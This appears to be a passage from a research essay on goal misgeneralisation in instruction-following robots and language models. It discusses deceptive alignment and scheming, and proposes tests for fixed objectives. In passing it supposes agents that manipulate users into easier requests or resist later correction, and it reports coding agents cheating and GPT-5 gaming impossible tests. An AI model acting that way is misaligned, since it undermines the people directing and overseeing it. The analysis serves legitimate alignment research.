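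Hubinger and colleagues describe something similar to the obedient agent: a system that could be aligned because its objective "points to" its model of what training was meant to achieve, instead of containing that goal directly. Carlsmith doubts that this distinction is clear, since a goal like "get gold coins" also seems to point to something in the agent's model of the world. A reader commenting on *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* suggests that a model could aim to learn the goal while running and then follow it, but wonders whether training would produce such an objective early on.

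*More variations on pseudo-alignment* notes that even an agent with a pointer can go wrong, because the pointer may lead to an unreliable stand-in for the intended goal. Zhang and colleagues' robots, which went to the requested object's old position, are a simple behavioural example, whatever their internal mechanism. Going where the word usually led gives the same result as following the instruction until someone moves the object.

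The objection also raises the question of why an agent follows instructions, which instruction swaps don't address. Three different kinds of agent would all fetch the bowl when asked. An agent that merely responds to its current instruction has no reason to care what the next one will be. An agent that wants outcomes to match instructions could either change the outcome or get the user to ask for something easier. An agent committed to its first instruction might resist a later correction.

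To tell instruction tracking, habit and a fixed objective apart, researchers could change the instruction halfway through a task, or give the agent a harmless way to influence which instruction comes next. In a typical robot test, the experimenter sets the instruction in advance and the robot arm can't change it.

### What weak robot policies reveal about capable planners

Another objection is that these robots are too limited to tell us much about agents that can plan. A VLA may go to the wrong cup because it never learned what "left" refers to in that scene. A capable planner would understand the request and work out how to carry it out without needing a practised movement.

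The objection is strong for fixed objectives. If a policy can't find an object that has been moved, its behavior can't show that it would pursue that object persistently, or that a better planner wouldn't. Carlsmith makes the related point that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, adapts flexibly enough to win games, but that scheming would require considerably more goal-directedness than StarCraft does. We can't conclude, just because an arm reaches for the usual cup, that a more capable system would plan secretly for long-term aims.

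It is weaker against the explanation of how drift arises, because a capable learner has no more incentive than a weak one to use a redundant instruction. But a capable model may have had earlier training that required it to use the words it was given. π0.7's broad training may have helped it put dishes in the bin when asked, even though its data contained a strong pattern of doing something else. Newer language models also drifted less than older ones in the investment test. These comparisons suggest that more capable models often track instructions better, though they don't isolate capability as the cause.

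The trend has exceptions. Longer reasoning made some language models more likely to solve the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one they were given, and coding agents generally cheated more when they had more tools. A capable agent that drifts can also pursue the wrong goal more effectively, as GPT-5 did with the impossible tests.

Limited capability also makes drift harder to measure. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent may fail repeatedly because it lacks an ability rather than the goal. They found that language-model agents, including frontier models, did poorly in mazes where they could see only part of the map, and often retraced their steps. Such an agent could fail to reach a requested square without preferring any other.

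Researchers could make a better comparison by fine-tuning models of increasing capability on the same skewed demonstrations and asking each for the rare target. They could first measure how well each model reaches that target when the usual one is absent, as Everitt and colleagues' measure requires, then put the usual target back and block the way to it. If more capable models went around the barrier to fetch the usual target instead of the requested one, that would be the first good evidence of a fixed objective in a robot that takes instructions.
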